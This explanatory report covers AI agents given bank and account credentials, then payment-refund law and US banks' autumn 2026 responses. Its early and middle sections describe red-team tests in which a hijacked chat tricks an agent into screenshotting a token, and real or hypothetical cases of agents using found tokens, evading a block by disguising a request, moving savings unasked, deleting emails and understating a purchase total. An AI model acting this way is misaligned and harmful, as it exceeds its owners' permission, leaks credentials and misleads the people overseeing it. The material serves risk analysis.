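Okta, a company that sells login systems, tested how OpenClaw agents handle credentials their owners give them. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports that an agent requested login details in a Telegram chat when asked to set up a recurring task on X. Telegram does not encrypt such chats end to end, so it could read a password sent there, as could anyone who got into the user's account.

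The testers then assumed that an attacker had taken over that account. They asked the agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the owner's computer, to retrieve a token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be unsafe. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token on the computer's screen. The testers reset the conversation, so the agent no longer knew what was on the screen, and asked for a screenshot. The agent sent a screenshot showing the token to the chat.

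In another test, the agent gave away the refresh token for a Gmail account and only then warned that the user should revoke it. When the testers asked a small model without the usual safety training to fill in a form on a pie shop's website, it put all its stored passwords and keys in the email address field, although nobody had tried to trick it.

Other agents refused. One built on Claude acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context but would not write code that exposed them. Kirk and Daly don't report how often each result occurred, so their tests show what can happen but not how likely it is. Okta also sells products for managing agents' access. But the screenshot attack required no technical skill once the attacker was in the chat account.

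### What each stolen credential opens

| Credential | What it opens | Does a second factor still stop the thief? | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The whole account | Usually, unless the thief can also read the codes | Change it and log out all devices |
| Login cookie | The session it belongs to | Not at login, though a bank may ask for a code before a payment | Log out of that session or of all devices |
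| Access or refresh token | The data and actions the owner allowed | No, because the owner already passed that check | Disconnect the program in the account's settings |
| Authenticator secret | Nothing alone, but it produces every later code | The thief has this factor but still needs the password | Set up the authenticator again with a new key |
| OpenClaw's control token | The agent and everything it can reach | Not if the agent can read the codes | Create a new token and close outside access |

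The cookie is the easiest item in the table to overlook. On some sites, changing the password leaves existing sessions open, so a thief with the cookie can stay logged in. After a program is disconnected, its last access token may also keep working until it expires. Of these items, a read-only token for bank data does the least harm if stolen, but a stolen mailbox token can do more harm than a stolen bank password.

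A quick response to a theft matters because thieves can now sort stolen credentials automatically. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* describes a ten-day campaign, unrelated to OpenClaw, in which criminals used AI to test which credentials worked and rank them by likely resale value.

An owner who changes the bank password on an infected computer gives the thief the new one. It is safer to stop the agent first and change passwords from another device, starting with the email account that receives the password resets. Before restarting the agent, the owner should check its skills, regular tasks and memory, or reinstall it without the old files.

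### At home or with a large company

A company that hosts agents can install a security fix for all its customers at once, whereas people who run OpenClaw must update their own copies. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, about six a day. In early February, McCauley and colleagues found that roughly a third of exposed servers lacked the fix for a flaw that let a malicious web page take control after one click. The fix was only days old, so many of those servers' owners may have installed it soon afterwards.

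ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits has since confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in the software, none of them critical, and that the developers fixed all those that needed action. One lesson was that the software must recheck permissions during long tasks so that revoking access also stops work already under way.

An agent that runs at home can keep its cookies and tokens on the owner's disk, but unless the model also runs there, the model's provider receives the text the agent reads, including any one-time codes. Help Net Security notes that this happens even in OpenClaw's incognito mode. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* warns that a provider may keep logs that its employees can read or that a breach could expose. If a company hosts the agent, it may hold the cookies and tokens as well.

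A breach at a large company can affect many people at once. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had about 1.5 million registered agents when researchers found that anyone could read its database, including the agents' secret keys. An outsider could use those keys to impersonate an agent on the forum, but a similar mistake at a company that stores bank logins would be much more serious.

For a single owner, the size of a breach matters less than the chance of being in one. Suppose 100,000 people run agents at home, and each has a 1% chance per year of having their credentials stolen. About 1,000 of them would be victims each year. If one company hosted all 100,000 agents and had a 0.1% chance per year of a breach that exposed every customer, each person's risk would be a tenth as large, but one breach would affect all 100,000. The real chances are unknown, and a large store of bank logins would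 attract more capable thieves than one home computer. Thousands of home users could also have their credentials stolen at once if they download the same malicious skill.

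## Losses from the agent's own mistakes

An agent can also lose its owner's money when nobody is attacking it. It may misread a price, pay the wrong person or the wrong amount, or repeat a payment it has misclassified as failed. It may also treat a step nobody asked for as necessary to the task and take it. Jake Williams, an analyst at the security advisory firm IANS, told Scripps News that a "rogue" agent may simply be carrying out its task in a way its developer or user did not anticipate.

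Unlike an injection, a mistake can happen in any task. Suppose an agent makes five purchases a week and each has a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong. Over a year of 260 purchases, the chance of at least one bad purchase is 1 − 0.999²⁶⁰, or about 23%. The 0.1% is illustrative, and the real rate surely depends on the task.

### A declined card

Banks have reported agents acting beyond their instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. In the article's hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to buy something with a card that has reached its limit, and the agent moves money from another account to pay for it.

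In a hypothetical example, the owner tells the agent to order a $480 washing machine with the debit card saved at the shop. The checking account behind the card holds $150, and the owner's savings account holds $2,000.

1. The agent places the order, and the bank declines the card.
2. The agent logs in to the bank to find out why and sees both balances.
3. It moves $400 from savings to checking.
4. It places the order again, and the payment goes through.

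The owner specified what to buy and which card to use, but not what to do if the card failed or whether the agent could touch the savings. The agent decided both in the way that completed the purchase. If the owner was keeping the savings for a $1,900 tax bill, that account is now $300 short. The owner may also have kept the checking balance low on purpose to limit what the card could spend, in which case the agent bypassed that limit to complete the purchase.

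Suppose the bank texts a one-time code before it allows the transfer. If only the owner can read the code, the agent has to ask for it, and the owner learns that the card failed and that the agent is trying to use the savings. The owner can then refuse or pay some other way. An agent that can read the texts enters the code itself, and the owner may find out about the transfer only when the tax payment fails. Banks introduced codes to keep thieves out, but a code that only the owner can read also gives the owner a chance to catch the agent's mistakes.

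The code helps only if the bank asks for one, and EU rules do not require banks to ask when customers transfer money between their own accounts at the same bank. The code would be more likely to matter if the savings were at a different bank.

The agent could pay twice at step 4. If the shop's page freezes after the agent clicks the payment button, the agent may not know whether the order went through, and clicking again could buy a second washing machine. Payment software often attaches a unique number to each payment so that the server can ignore duplicates, but an agent that restarts the checkout may create a new order with a new number. Checking for a confirmation email or a pending payment before trying again would be safer.

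An agent can repeat a mistake many times before its user stops it. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also republishes news, describes a software engineer named Boyd who connected OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage. The agent sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and other people in their contacts before he shut it down.

### Unwanted purchases and transfers

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes an unrequested purchase by Operator, an early agent from OpenAI. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found some for $5.99, but that shop had a $20 minimum order. It then went to the delivery service Instacart, where Fowler had logged in for the search and had a saved credit card, and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, a tip and other fees brought the total to $31.43.

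OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert in his credit card app. Operator also understated the total, reporting it as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees.

In another of Fowler's tests, he asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The website offered a plan that cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying, but Operator had missed the minus sign. Fowler noticed the error because he checked the page himself. An agent with permission to change the plan could have signed him up based on the wrong price.

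An agent can also meet the owner's request at an unacceptable price. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* cites a New York Times account of Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent arranged one for $30,000, which he could not afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet makes the agent, told CBS News that conflicting instructions can cause such problems and that Tasklet does not yet recommend using agents for shopping.

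Selling through an agent carries similar risks. According to Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item*, Matt Robb let Meta's assistant Muse handle his listing for a used keyboard in September 2026. Robb said it agreed to a price of $10, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup without asking him. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Little money was at stake, but Robb could not take back his address. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the agent that canceled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list also couldn't reverse its mistake, according to its reply when its owner asked it to undo the cancellation.

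Some agents spend money and get nothing for it. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* describes an experiment in which the mathematician Hannah Fry gave an OpenClaw agent a real credit card. The agent used up $100 trying to buy paperclips and could not get past the tests that websites use to block bots.

The largest of these losses was the mistaken cryptocurrency transfer mentioned earlier, which an agent called Lobstar Wilde made in February 2026. An X user had asked it for 4 SOL, worth about $310, for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent chose to pay in its own LOBSTAR tokens. About 52,400 of these were worth 4 SOL, but it sent 52.4 million, a thousand times as many.

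BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) values the tokens at $250,000 to $450,000 on paper, though the recipient could sell them for only about $40,000 because the market was so thin. The post gives two explanations for the transfer: a decimal error, and a crash after which the agent lost track of its earlier conversation. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* also traces the transfer to a session reset. Both explanations could be true, since an agent that no longer remembers its holdings is less likely to notice that an amount is absurd.

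### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had followed her instructions for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but in her main inbox it started deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

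TechBriefly reports that Summer Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database lists the case as an attempted deletion. Yue lost no money, but an agent with bank access that failed in the same way could make payments it was only meant to suggest.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* points to context compaction as the likely cause. When a session's text outgrows the context window, the software compresses it so the agent can keep working. The large inbox probably triggered this, and the compressed version may have left out the order to wait. Yue had also deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, though she thought she might have missed one.

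Her instruction was clear, so vague wording did not cause the failure. The agent's weeks of good behavior on the test inbox were poor evidence of how it would handle a larger one, because the test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction. An owner could make the same mistake by testing an agent on one month of bank transactions and then giving it ten years of them.

### How often models exceed their instructions

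Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was more prone than Opus 4.5 to "overly agentic behavior" when operating a computer, though not enough to affect the decision to release it.

Papirus's video about that report, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, describes two cases from Anthropic's internal use. In one, someone asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in. It found another person's access token on the system and used that instead of asking for a login. In the other, it needed information from an internal knowledge base but had no tool to access it, so it messaged a bot using a Slack token it had found.

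Much like the agent with the declined card, the model ran into an obstacle and found another way to finish the task without asking permission. The report does not seem to give a rate for this. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model sent unauthorized emails in "some rare instances" and that the aggressive pursuit of tokens occurred in an internal pilot.

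The problem persists in later models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of incidents from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that obtained credentials for messaging and code-storage services by inspecting the memory of running programs. In another incident, a restriction stopped the model from starting a program with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising its request. These individual incidents don't show how often such behavior occurs. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

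OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, including by taking unrequested actions, "though absolute rates remain low". NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says OpenAI simulated the model's behavior on OpenAI's internal coding work and counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect.

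After its release, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases. The Decoder reports that these users had given the model full access to their computers. The model tried to change the setting for a temporary folder and instead erased the folder that held all the user's files. This was a technical error rather than a decision to exceed instructions, but full access made it much more damaging.

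Almost all of this evidence comes from coding or office work, not banking. It shows that capable models sometimes use credentials or take steps their users did not authorize. How often they would do so in banking is unknown, and companies may train models to be more careful with bank accounts. Operator, for example, required users to watch it on banking websites and stopped working if they didn't.

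### What would prevent these mistakes

No outside text told Operator to buy the eggs, so ignoring instructions in such text would not have prevented the purchase. The same is true of most of the other cases.

| Case | Would distrust of outside text have helped? | What could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The washing machine | No | No access to savings, or a code only the owner can read |
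| The eggs | No | A reliable confirmation step, or no saved card |
| The Davos slot | No | A maximum price |
| The deleted inbox | No | Read-only access to the mailbox |
| The keyboard sale | Only partly, since the agent had to deal with a buyer | The owner's approval of the price and the pickup |
| Lobstar Wilde | Yes, if it had ignored strangers who asked for money | A cap on each transfer |

Clearer instructions would have helped in some of these cases. Heyneman could have named a maximum fee, and the owner of the savings account could have told the agent to stop if the card failed. But owners can't foresee every gap in their instructions. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a vacation with a $3,000 budget. An agent could stay under that amount and still choose a nonrefundable fare or add insurance the traveler doesn't want.

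Yue's case shows why a written instruction is not enough to prevent serious harm. With read-only access, the agent could still have suggested which emails to delete, but it could not have deleted them, even after it lost her instruction. A confirmation step also works better if the surrounding software enforces it, since a model may lose an instruction to request confirmation.

### Telling a mistake from an attack afterwards

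It can be hard to establish why money left an account. SFist's *East Bay Man Says His Bank Account Was Hacked Via Claude Add-On* (2026) describes Jason Weitzman, a former information security director who found hundreds of euros in gift card purchases that he said he had not made. He blamed a third-party skill connected to Claude. Anthropic found no evidence of a breach of Claude and said someone had compromised his device. Chase treated the charges as authorized because the records mentioned Claude and the activity came from his usual internet address.

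Anthropic refunded him after a television station took up the case, but neither the refund nor the bank's evidence established what caused the purchases. A malicious skill, an injected instruction or an agent's own mistake could each have produced purchases from the same address.

The records that could show which of these explanations is correct are often in different places. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) notes that a shop may recognize the company behind an agent without knowing which agent placed the order. The researcher describes a system that would link the owner's instructions, the agent's actions, and the records of the shop and the payment service. The protocol PYMNTS covered would record the terms a shop offered and what the agent accepted.

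The agent's transcript, if complete, is usually the most useful record for telling a mistake from an attack. An injection is likely if the transcript shows that the agent read a stranger's payment request just before paying, while a mistake is more likely if it shows only the owner's request and an ordinary shop page. But an ordinary page could also influence the agent without anyone intending an attack, for example by urging visitors to order before a price rises.

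Some losses result from both an outsider's request and the agent's own mistake. SetMyClaw's *An AI Agent Just Sent $250K to a Stranger on X* reports that Nik Pash, who developed the agent Lobstar Wilde, argued that the transfer was not a prompt injection. The stranger had openly asked for about $310, and the agent's error multiplied the amount by a thousand. But without the request, the agent would have had no reason to send him anything.

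## Which payments can be reversed, and who bears the loss

When an agent sends money to the wrong place, the money may be recoverable from the recipient, or the law may require the bank or card company to refund the agent's owner from its own funds. A bank usually can't recall an instant transfer that has arrived. But a US bank may still have to refund the owner if the law counts the transfer as unauthorized, which roughly means made without the account holder's authority.

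### Ways to undo each type of payment

The table describes US practice. An owner who disagrees with a bank's or card company's decision can complain to a regulator, sue or go to arbitration, depending on the contract.

| Payment | How fast the money moves | How the owner might get it back | Who decides a dispute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Approval takes seconds, but the owner pays the bill weeks later | The card company cancels an unauthorized charge, or takes the money back from a shop that did not deliver | The card company, under federal law and its network's rules |
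| Debit card | The money leaves the account at once or within days | The bank refunds an unauthorized charge, and network rules may cover undelivered goods | The bank, under federal law and its network's rules |
| Ordinary bank transfer | Hours to a few days | The owner cancels it before the bank sends it, or the bank refunds it if it was unauthorized | The bank, under federal law |
| Instant transfer | Seconds | The bank refunds it if it was unauthorized; otherwise the recipient usually has to agree to return it | The bank, under federal law |
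| Cryptocurrency from the owner's own wallet | Usually seconds to an hour | The recipient returns it, or an exchange freezes it | Nobody, unless police or a court get involved |

A credit card is usually the safest of these for an agent's purchases, because the owner can dispute a charge before paying for it. US law gives cardholders 60 days after the statement to dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not what they ordered, and they can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. With a debit card, the money has already left the checking account, so a rent payment could bounce while the bank investigates. Federal law also does not give debit card users an equivalent right to dispute charges for undelivered goods. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the two kinds of card give shoppers different grounds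 for disputing an agent's purchase.

Neither card protects the owner much if the agent orders two washing machines by mistake and the shop delivers both. The owner depends on the shop's returns policy. According to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026), the retailer Target now classifies purchases made through AI agents as authorized by the customer.

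Bank transfers are harder to undo, partly because banks can rely on the account number alone. Citi (2026) tells customers in its online agreement that the recipient's bank may pay whoever holds the account with that number, and that the transfer may be final even if the customer named someone else. An agent that copies the electricity company's name and a thief's account number from a forged bill could therefore send the thief a payment that can't be reversed.

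When cryptocurrency is stolen from the owner's own wallet, there is no bank to ask for a refund, so the victims of the Bankr thefts depended on the attacker or Bankr to repay them. Lawyers disagree about whether US payment law covers accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges.

### When a US bank must refund a transfer

The main rules are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's account, including instant payments between people. It does not cover business accounts or most wire transfers, which banks use for large or urgent payments.

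The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, explains it in a guide for banks. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

- someone other than the consumer initiated it
- that person had no actual authority to do so
- the consumer received no benefit from it

The regulation's protection against unauthorized transfers excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", defined as a card, code or other means of access that a consumer can use to make a transfer. This includes a bank password. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds their permission to make transfers. The account holder is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer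 authorized.

The exclusion does not apply to someone who got the access device through fraud or robbery. If a thief phones a customer posing as the bank and persuades them to reveal a texted code, the customer has not "furnished" the code in the legal sense, and the thief's transfer is unauthorized.

If a transfer is unauthorized, the customer's share of the loss depends mainly on how quickly they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text of the rule, sets these limits when an access device has been lost or stolen:

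| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later than that, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized transfer | $500 |
| Later still | The amount above, plus all unauthorized transfers made after the 60 days and before the report |

For the higher amounts, the bank must also show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example. A customer learns on Monday that a thief has stolen their debit card but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer owes $50 of the first amount and $450 of the second, which brings the total to the $500 limit. If the thief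 had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer would owe $150 ($50 plus $100), because the thief took most of the money before the deadline.

The 60 days start when the bank sends the statement, even if the customer hasn't read it. A customer who has an agent read the statements could miss the deadline if the agent's summary omits a suspicious payment. The bank must allow more time if something like a hospital stay caused the delay, but relying on an agent's summary probably wouldn't qualify.

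A consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Someone who writes the PIN on their debit card has the same protection as anyone else, so an owner whose agent kept the bank password in an unencrypted file should have it too. The Act also forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. Card companies can offer more than the law requires, and Benton notes that the major networks generally promise zero liability for unauthorized debit card purchases, with some exceptions.

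When a customer reports an error, the bank must investigate promptly and reasonably. The CFPB found that one institution broke this rule by automatically rejecting disputes from customers who had previously bought from the same merchant. A familiar IP address seems to be just as weak as a past purchase as evidence that the customer authorized a payment, if the agent, or malware, runs on the customer's own computer. Chase relied partly on such an address when it treated Jason Weitzman's disputed gift card purchases as authorized.

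Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50 however late they report it. But it defines authority more broadly, to include apparent authority, where the cardholder's own behavior gave others good reason to believe that someone had permission. An owner who saves a card at a shop and lets an agent order there may have created that impression, which gives the card company another argument that the purchase was authorized.

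### Four payments that an owner might dispute

Suppose an owner has given an agent their bank password and access to texted codes, and $900 leaves their US checking account.

**The agent does as told.** If the owner told the agent to pay the landlord $900 and it did, the payment is clearly authorized. Even if the "landlord" was a scammer who had deceived the owner, the owner usually has no right to a refund from the bank, because they intended the payment.

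**The agent makes a mistake.** Suppose the agent pays $900 instead of $90 for a storage unit because it typed an extra zero. A bank could compare the agent to a co-worker who exceeds their authority, which would make the owner fully liable. It could also treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, in which case the owner initiated the payment and still bears the loss.

The owner will probably bear the loss if the agent made the payment and nobody else was involved, though no court appears to have ruled on such a case. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. The owner's lawyer might argue that the regulation's exclusion doesn't apply to the agent, because it covers only a "person" with access, defined as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. That argument mostly fails, because if the agent isn't a person,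 its payment doesn't count as unauthorized in the first place.

The owner could try to recover the money from the company that makes the agent. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, but this is one official's view, not a rule. Someone who runs free software at home may have no company to claim against.

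**An outsider redirects the agent by prompt injection.** This is the hardest case. The owner can argue that the attacker initiated the transfer without authority and gave the owner nothing in return. In a CFPB example that supports this argument, a thief who hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to send money has made an unauthorized transfer. The thief uses the victim's own device and stored access, much as an attacker does with a hijacked agent.

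The bank can reply that the attacker never had the password. The agent made the transfer, and the owner had voluntarily given the agent access. The fraud exception covers a person who obtained the access device by fraud, but the attacker only influenced software that already had it. The regulation was not written with such software in mind, and its text supports both arguments.

The owner's argument is stronger if a hidden command took control of the agent than if the agent paid a forged bill. The first resembles hacking, while the second is closer to a mistake by a deceived human bookkeeper who had the owner's permission to make payments. Hill (2026) reports in Law360, a legal news service, that financial services attorneys expect payments by agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

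**A thief steals the password from the agent.** The owner's position is much stronger in this case. Under the CFPB's guide, a hacker's transfer is unauthorized even if the consumer willingly shared the account details with the company they were stolen from, such as a lender or a shop. The ordinary liability limits apply. The same reasoning should cover a password stolen from an agent's files or from the company that hosts the agent. A court could disagree, because the guide explains the law but is not itself a regulation, though it follows the regulation closely on this point.

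The owner may find it harder to show what happened. The Act places the burden of proof on the bank, but the owner may still need the agent's transcript to challenge the bank's conclusion.

Telling the bank promptly helps with mistakes and prompt injections as well as theft. Once the bank knows that the agent no longer has permission, the exclusion stops applying to later transfers, but the owner remains responsible for earlier ones.

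### Liability in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to £35 if someone used a lost or stolen card or credential. The EU's second Payment Services Directive has a similar rule with a €50 limit. Under both, the bank's record that someone used the correct password and code does not by itself prove that the customer authorized the payment.

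Under UK and EU law, a customer can lose the whole amount if they deliberately or through gross negligence failed to protect their credentials. A bank could argue that typing the password into a general-purpose agent meets that standard. Customers may use licensed companies to read their accounts or start payments without breaching this duty, but a home installation of OpenClaw has no such license. An owner whose agent leaks the password could therefore be worse off in London or Paris than in New York, where negligence does not raise the limits on the customer's loss.

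The UK gives more protection to customers who are tricked into making a payment. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most of these consumers for domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, and the customer's bank may deduct up to £100. Customers who were grossly negligent can lose this protection. The rules were written for scams that deceive a person, and it isn't clear whether they apply if only the agent read a forged bill. They don't cover mistakes the agent makes when no scammer is involved.

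EU law has no comparable general refund for such payments and relies more on prevention. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before a transfer. This could prevent payment of a forged bill, but only if the agent stops the transfer or passes the warning on to the customer.

A new EU Payment Services Regulation would extend refunds to customers deceived by a scammer posing as their bank. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. It applies only after formal adoption and a transition period, so the older directive still governs payments made in 2026. This refund would not help an owner whose agent paid the wrong amount.

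### Agents inside accounts, October and November 2026

In autumn 2026, US banks began to address these questions in public. Meta had released its assistant Muse a few weeks earlier, and some customers were giving agents their bank passwords. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent in because the risk to customers and the bank was too great.

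On 22 October, Axios reported that large banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Its reporter Madison Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had shared their passwords. In others, Axios found signs of agents acting without approval, such as calling a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. Mills said the agents were not hacking or draining accounts.

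Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported the same day that major banks were blocking agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that only Axios, which also relied on unnamed sources, reported that agents had exceeded their instructions. According to Gulf News, neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money, and a banking source warned Reuters against automatically calling the activity unauthorized when customers had shared their logins. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents but said it had seen no rogue ones on its systems.

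These reports show that customers were giving agents their logins and that banks objected. They are weak evidence that agents often disobeyed their owners, since a bank can see what an agent did but usually not what the owner asked for.

The firms responded differently. The table draws on Citi's agreement, Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), and summaries in the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), IBTimes UK, and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

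| Firm | Outside agents that log in or move money | What it tells customers about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not allowed | A customer who lets an agent in authorizes everything it does |
| Citi | Not allowed | The same, including use of credentials that the agent leaks |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk, though the bank may block some tools | The bank may treat the agent's requests as the customer's own |
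| Bank of America | Restricted | Customers may be responsible for what follows from sharing a login |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Customers and brokers cannot control an outside agent |
| PNC | No transactions from December unless the bank permits them | Customers are responsible for agents they let in |
| Citizens | Warns customers about the risk | Customers could be responsible for agents they authorize |

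Under most of these restrictions, customers can still share balances and transactions through an approved read-only connection. PYMNTS lists JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab as firms that allow or are building this kind of access but refuse to let outside agents move money.

Few attempts may be reaching the banks so far. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm blocks "tens and twenties" each week, which the National Law Review reports as 10 to 20 and PYMNTS as dozens. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said most people don't know what agents are, according to *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid.

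### How far the new terms can shift the loss

In November, Citi published a new section on agents that advises customers not to let an outside agent use their accounts. Citi says it will treat whatever the agent does as authorized by the customer, even if the agent misreads instructions or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".

This changes little for an agent's ordinary mistakes. Regulation E already makes customers fully liable when someone they gave access to exceeds their authority, so a bank would probably have won a dispute over such a mistake under its old terms too. Wells Fargo had a similar clause for people before it wrote one for software. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats every transaction by a customer's human delegate as authorized, including those the customer "did not want or intend".

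Citi says it will treat anyone who uses a password leaked by a customer's agent as authorized, and that it has no obligation to investigate. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers are now fully at fault even if the agent gets hacked. This matches what the banks say but probably overstates their legal position. The CFPB counts a transfer as unauthorized if a hacker made it with login details stolen from a third party. Regulation requires the bank to investigate once the customer reports the transfer, and the Act does not let a contract remove either protection.

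The clause could still have effect where the Act does not apply, such as on business accounts and most wire transfers. Citi's customers also agree to be bound by any transfer request that the bank verifies through its security procedures, which may include a code. An agent that can read the code might complete a wire transfer that the customer has little chance of recovering. Even for ordinary transfers, the new wording may discourage customers from claiming refunds they are owed.

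Under Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, customers must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request, according to Realtid. The trade newspaper American Banker believes Wells Fargo is the first bank to tie a customer's liability to such proof. The bank says it needs the proof because customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it cannot see them do it.

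Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop, but it carried on. Under Regulation E, if the customer also told the bank, later transfers by the agent should no longer fall under the exclusion, even if the customer has no record of instructing the agent to stop. If the customer told only the agent, the customer probably remains liable.

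When a customer tells the bank that an agent no longer has permission, the bank also needs a way to cut off the agent's access. Wells Fargo gives each human delegate a separate username, so it can cut off one delegate without locking out the owner. If an agent uses the owner's own login, the bank can stop it only by changing that login or blocking the device. The National Law Review advises banks to write terms that let them replace credentials and reset registered devices when a customer withdraws permission.

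### Arguments about blocking

Banks argue for blocking agents because they lose control of logins when an agent uses the customer's password and codes. The National Law Review adds that criminals are already using fake agents for phishing. Blocking agents may also protect customers from losses they would have to bear themselves, since the law gives them little claim against the bank for an agent's mistake.

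The main argument against blocking agents is that the money belongs to the customers. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that most of the activity Axios described came from agents that users had authorized and was in no way a cyberattack. He thinks banks should support such agents, but his position is closer to the banks' than the argument over "rogue agents" suggests, because he accepts read-only access as a possible limit and calls full access with the user's password a different category of risk.

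Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move idle money from checking accounts, which pay roughly 0.1% on average, to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. The National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan Chase is building its own tool to move customers' idle cash, Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley, and Citi's new terms exempt the AI tools it provides.

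Even a bank with no deposits to lose would have good reason to reject software that logs in as its customer. But banks' interest in keeping deposits gives customers reason to question a ban on every method an outside agent could use to move money, including methods that identify the agent and limit its payments. Schwab's planned connection would let outside tools read balances but not start transfers. This would prevent theft and mistakes, but also stop an agent from moving savings to a competitor.

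IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* describes a less restrictive proposal from Bank of America. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to make sure a human authorizes any money leaving an account. An agent could then find a better savings rate and prepare the transfer, but the owner would decide whether to send it. The bank is also working out who would be liable for payments that agents make.

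Regulators have not settled how much access banks must give. In 2024 the CFPB required banks to share account data for free with companies that customers choose, but a court stopped it from enforcing the rule. The agency sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026 and had not published a final version when the banks acted. It still has to decide whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. Its decision could determine whether an outside agent gets a proper connection to the bank or keeps using the customer's password.

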